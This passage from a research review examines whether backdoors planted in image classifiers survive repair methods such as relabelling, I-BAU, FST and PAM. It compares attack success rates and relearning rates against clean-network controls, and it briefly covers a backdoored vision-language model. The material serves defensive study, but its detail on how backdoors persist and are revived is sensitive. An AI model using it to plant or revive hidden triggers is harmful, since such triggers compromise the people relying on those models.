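| Input-Aware | 88.3%, 92.4% | 10.4%, 85.0% | 21.1%, 74.2% |

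An ASR of about 10% is the minimum in this test, so the original triggers had stopped working, except for the Input-Aware trigger after BAN. The alternative triggers still worked on most images.

The paper gives no pixel limit for the results after NAD and BAN. Its main text uses a limit of 32 for the search before repair, but its appendix lists 8 as the default. The limit was probably 32, because a plain search with a limit of 8 fooled the unrepaired Input-Aware network on only 22% of images. If so, the repairs reduced the search's success rate by 7 to 36 percentage points.

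The team relabelled by fine-tuning each network for five passes on correctly labelled images, a tenth of which carried the true trigger. The attack success rates of the white square, the blended picture and the warping fell close to chance, and the networks kept most of their clean accuracy. Relabelling did not fully remove the Input-Aware backdoor, probably because its pattern changes with every image. Alternative triggers found before relabelling often still worked afterwards, and a new search on the relabelled network again found effective ones.

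Abad and colleagues then tried relabelling the alternative triggers themselves, with a limit of 8. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, those same triggers afterwards still had ASRs of 98% for the white-square network, 96% for the blended picture, 99% for the warping and 18% for Input-Aware, which the team describes as a partial exception. Before any repair, the plain search had reached 98%, 97%, 99% and 22% on the same four backdoors. Relabelling therefore seems to have changed almost nothing, and the Input-Aware figure was already low before it.

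### The missing comparison with clean networks

Images with small optimised changes, called adversarial examples, also fool networks that nobody has poisoned. The 63% to 87% in the table is therefore evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same search does worse on a clean network. Abad and colleagues did not run that comparison. They tested clean networks only with the original triggers, which had no effect beyond chance. Their appendix varies the pixel limit, the number of steps and the emphasis on $d$, but always on poisoned networks. The control would have been simple to add, since a search aimed at one class needs neither a trigger nor a backdoor.

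Other results in the paper suggest that the control could change the conclusion. The search worked about as well without $d$ as with it. When the team searched for any wrong class rather than a particular one, the target class was among the least common results, at 1% for the warping backdoor. If poisoning had brought the target class unusually close to every image, it would more likely have been among the most common.

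Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) reported the reverse in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. Such mistakes favoured the target class in their backdoored networks, as they did in Niu and colleagues' plot. Mu and colleagues also proved, for a linear classifier and under certain assumptions, that a large part of the optimised change points in the same direction as the trigger. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but the ImageNet weights that Abad and colleagues started from may be part of it.

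Abad and colleagues' argument does not prove their claim that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers. At one point they define the backdoor region as all features that the last layer assigns to the target class, airplane. A clean network has that region too, since genuine airplane images map to it. Many different images can reach the region with or without poisoning, because the network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features.

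#### A comparison that includes clean networks

Zhu, Liang and Wu's 2024 study of re-activation comes closest to the missing control. They kept the original trigger and added the same optimised change to every image, altering each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared repaired networks with networks that had never been poisoned. The table gives the share of images classified as the target class when the attacker can see the weights.

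| Network and dataset | Never poisoned | Poisoned, then repaired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 8.9 points |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 16.4 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 13.8 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 31.3 |

Only the difference between repaired and clean networks can be due to the backdoor, and on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 it is small. The repaired networks also include some whose repair failed. Neural Cleanse, for example, left four of the seven CIFAR-10 backdoors with their original ASR. After I-BAU, the altered triggers worked on 84.8% of CIFAR-10 images, the same as on clean networks, but after FST, which resets the last layer and fine-tunes, they worked on 96.5%. An attacker who could only query the network reached a success rate of 59.9% on repaired ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and 57.0% on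 clean ones.

If one shared change of 0.05 fools a clean network on 85% of images, a search that can alter each image separately by up to 0.125 might well do the same without a trigger. The results of Abad and colleagues therefore show that someone with the weights can steer a repaired network to the target class even when the ASR for the original trigger is low, but not that the poisoning is responsible. Running the search with the same limit on clean networks and subtracting their success rate would give the backdoor's share. The best control would be a clean network put through the same repair, because fine-tuning itself can make a network easier or harder to fool.

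A pattern that works on many images does not prove that a classifier was poisoned. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 "natural backdoors" in 56 ordinary models from the internet. This complicates an earlier claim by Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, that a poisoned classifier has no secret backdoor. They based this claim on having built several working triggers for poisoned classifiers from colours and cropped pieces of adversarial images, which a person could do by eye without knowing the original trigger.

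In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that some of the backdoor survives repair. They too searched for small input changes that revive the backdoor, and their first version also fooled a clean network. They therefore added a penalty for fooling a network repaired by relabelling, which stood in for a clean one. The new changes raised the ASR on repaired networks by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean networks. The penalty accounts for part of that contrast, because the stand-in behaves much like a clean network. But the result still shows that the repaired networks differed from clean ones in a way that an attacker can exploit through the input. Changes made for one repair also worked on other repairs, though only on 32% of images.

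### How quickly a removed backdoor returns

In their main experiment, Min and colleagues tested whether repaired networks relearn the backdoor. They repaired CIFAR-10 networks, then trained them for five more passes on 1,000 images, one to ten of which were poisoned. They tested a small checkerboard patch, blended noise, the image-specific pattern SSBA and a clean-label attack. After repair, every ASR was below 6%. The table shows the ASR after the further training, for ResNet-18 and an original poison rate of 5%.

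| Network | Patch | Blended noise | SSBA | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Relabelling with the true trigger | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 100.0% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF (reconstructed trigger) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100.0% |
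| PAM | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Five repairs that looked successful had left something that made the backdoor far easier to relearn than it was for a clean control network to learn. The columns do not rank the triggers, because the number of poisoned images differed between triggers. Min and colleagues kept these numbers low because ten patched images were enough to raise a clean network's ASR considerably, so the test separates the networks only within a narrow range. The network design also matters, as the patch backdoor returned to an ASR of only 18% after I-BAU on a ResNet-50.

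Abad and colleagues found that the alternative triggers still worked after relabelling with the true trigger, and concluded that the backdoor had survived. But in Min and colleagues' test (the relabelling row), relabelled networks relearned the trigger about as slowly as clean ones. If most of the backdoor had survived relabelling, we would expect them to relearn it quickly. The two studies used different networks, but this result makes it more likely that the alternative triggers were largely exploiting the weakness that clean networks share.

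#### Moving further from the poisoned weights

To explain the difference between relabelling and the other repairs, Min and colleagues mixed the poisoned weights $\theta_0$ with the repaired weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_1$$

and measured the ASR of the mixture. With relabelling, the ASR stayed low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the poisoned network. With the other repairs, it had already risen above 20% on the way there, at mixtures not much past the halfway point. In their view, these repairs stop at the first weights where the trigger no longer works, and a short training run can carry the network back.

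Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), trains on clean images and on images with reconstructed triggers, all correctly labelled. It calculates the update at a point slightly closer to the poisoned weights than the current ones:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{\theta+\rho u}(x),y)\big],\qquad u=\frac{\theta_0-\theta}{\lVert\theta_0-\theta\rVert_2}$$

The network therefore has to classify triggered images correctly even after a step of length $\rho$ back towards the backdoor. For the blended trigger, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the ASR after further training from 33% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy before that training fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. By contrast, several gradient-ascent methods, such as Hoang's and BaEraser, penalise movement away from the poisoned weights to protect accuracy. This penalty might make the backdoor easier to relearn, but Min and colleagues did not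 test those methods.

PAM was less secure on TinyImageNet, where ASR averaged 7.5% after further training. The paper's text gives a figure below 4.5% for all three datasets, but its table contradicts this.

#### A wider test in 2026

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the relearning test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks included one that adds a reflection over the whole image, two clean-label attacks, and two designed to give triggered and clean images similar representations inside the network. The table gives averages over the ten attacks. Clean accuracy before repair was 90.3%.

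| Repair | ASR after repair | ASR after further training | Clean accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling with the true trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 87.4% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 83.1% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

PAM did much worse than in 2024, and not only on the new attacks. Its ASR for a BadNets backdoor was 58%, compared with 4% in Min and colleagues' own test. Zhu, Wei and colleagues blame PAM's dependence on BTI-DBF, which has trouble reconstructing triggers that the network detects with ordinary features. That explains the failures on the reflection and clean-label attacks better than the one on BadNets, which may be partly due to differences in the set-up.

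Relabelling with the true trigger does not always keep the backdoor from returning either. After further training, the ASR was below 3% on eight of the ten attacks, but it reached 26% for an image-specific pattern and 71% for the reflection, which had been at 2.6% before that training. A trigger can thus be easy to suppress and still easy to relearn, which the usual test after repair would not detect.

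BI-BAU, the team's own remedy, also trains on altered images with correct labels, but it chooses alterations that should make the poisoned network assign the image to the target class while a clean network would still classify it correctly. Training on these images should undo what the poisoning changed without changing anything else. The defender has no clean network, so the method uses the network under repair as an estimate of one, and alternates between improving the estimate and improving the images. Across four attacks, the average ASR after relearning was 65.7% with ordinary training on adversarial examples and 5.5% with BI-BAU.

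BI-BAU reduced accuracy by about six points on average in the ten-attack test. The team also designed two attacks against it that made triggered images resemble the target class internally. The backdoor stayed weak after further training, at 7.7%, but accuracy fell by 17.6 points. On a vision transformer, one version of BI-BAU let a BadNets backdoor return to 55%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues accept that an attack could defeat the method by tying the backdoor closely enough to the ordinary task.

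*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. After two repairs based on pruning, 50 poisoned examples were enough to bring back a high ASR. After OrthoPurify, which projects suspect directions out of the weights, the ASR rose much more slowly. The paper concludes that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but the test did not include the comparison with a never-poisoned model needed to support this.

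### Traces in the network's activity

A researcher can also look for the backdoor without reviving it. The backdoor existence coefficient, which Zhu, Liang and Wu introduced, compares the activity of backdoor-related neurons on triggered images. Let $S_D$ be the similarity between the repaired network and the poisoned one in a given layer, and $S_C$ the similarity between a clean network and the poisoned one. A network's similarity to itself is 1, so the coefficient for that layer is

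$$\frac{S_D-S_C}{1-S_C}$$

and the final value is the average over layers. With $S_D=0.7$ and $S_C=0.4$, it is 0.5, halfway between a clean network and the poisoned one. Many repaired networks with an ASR near zero still had high values. FST's was especially high, probably because resetting the last layer cuts the link to the target class but leaves the earlier response to the trigger in place. For most attacks, networks with higher values were also easier to fool with altered triggers. The measure needs both a clean network and the true trigger, so it is a tool for researchers more than for defenders.

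Zhu, Wei and colleagues also used this measure to support BI-BAU, after passing the values through a sigmoid function to keep them between 0 and 1. BI-BAU scored between 0.01 and 0.19, which they take to mean that its networks are close to clean ones. But a standard sigmoid turns 0, the value of a clean network, into 0.5. Scores far below 0.5 mean that the repaired network resembles the poisoned one even less than a clean network does. The repair may have removed the old response to the trigger, but it did not restore a clean network's activity.
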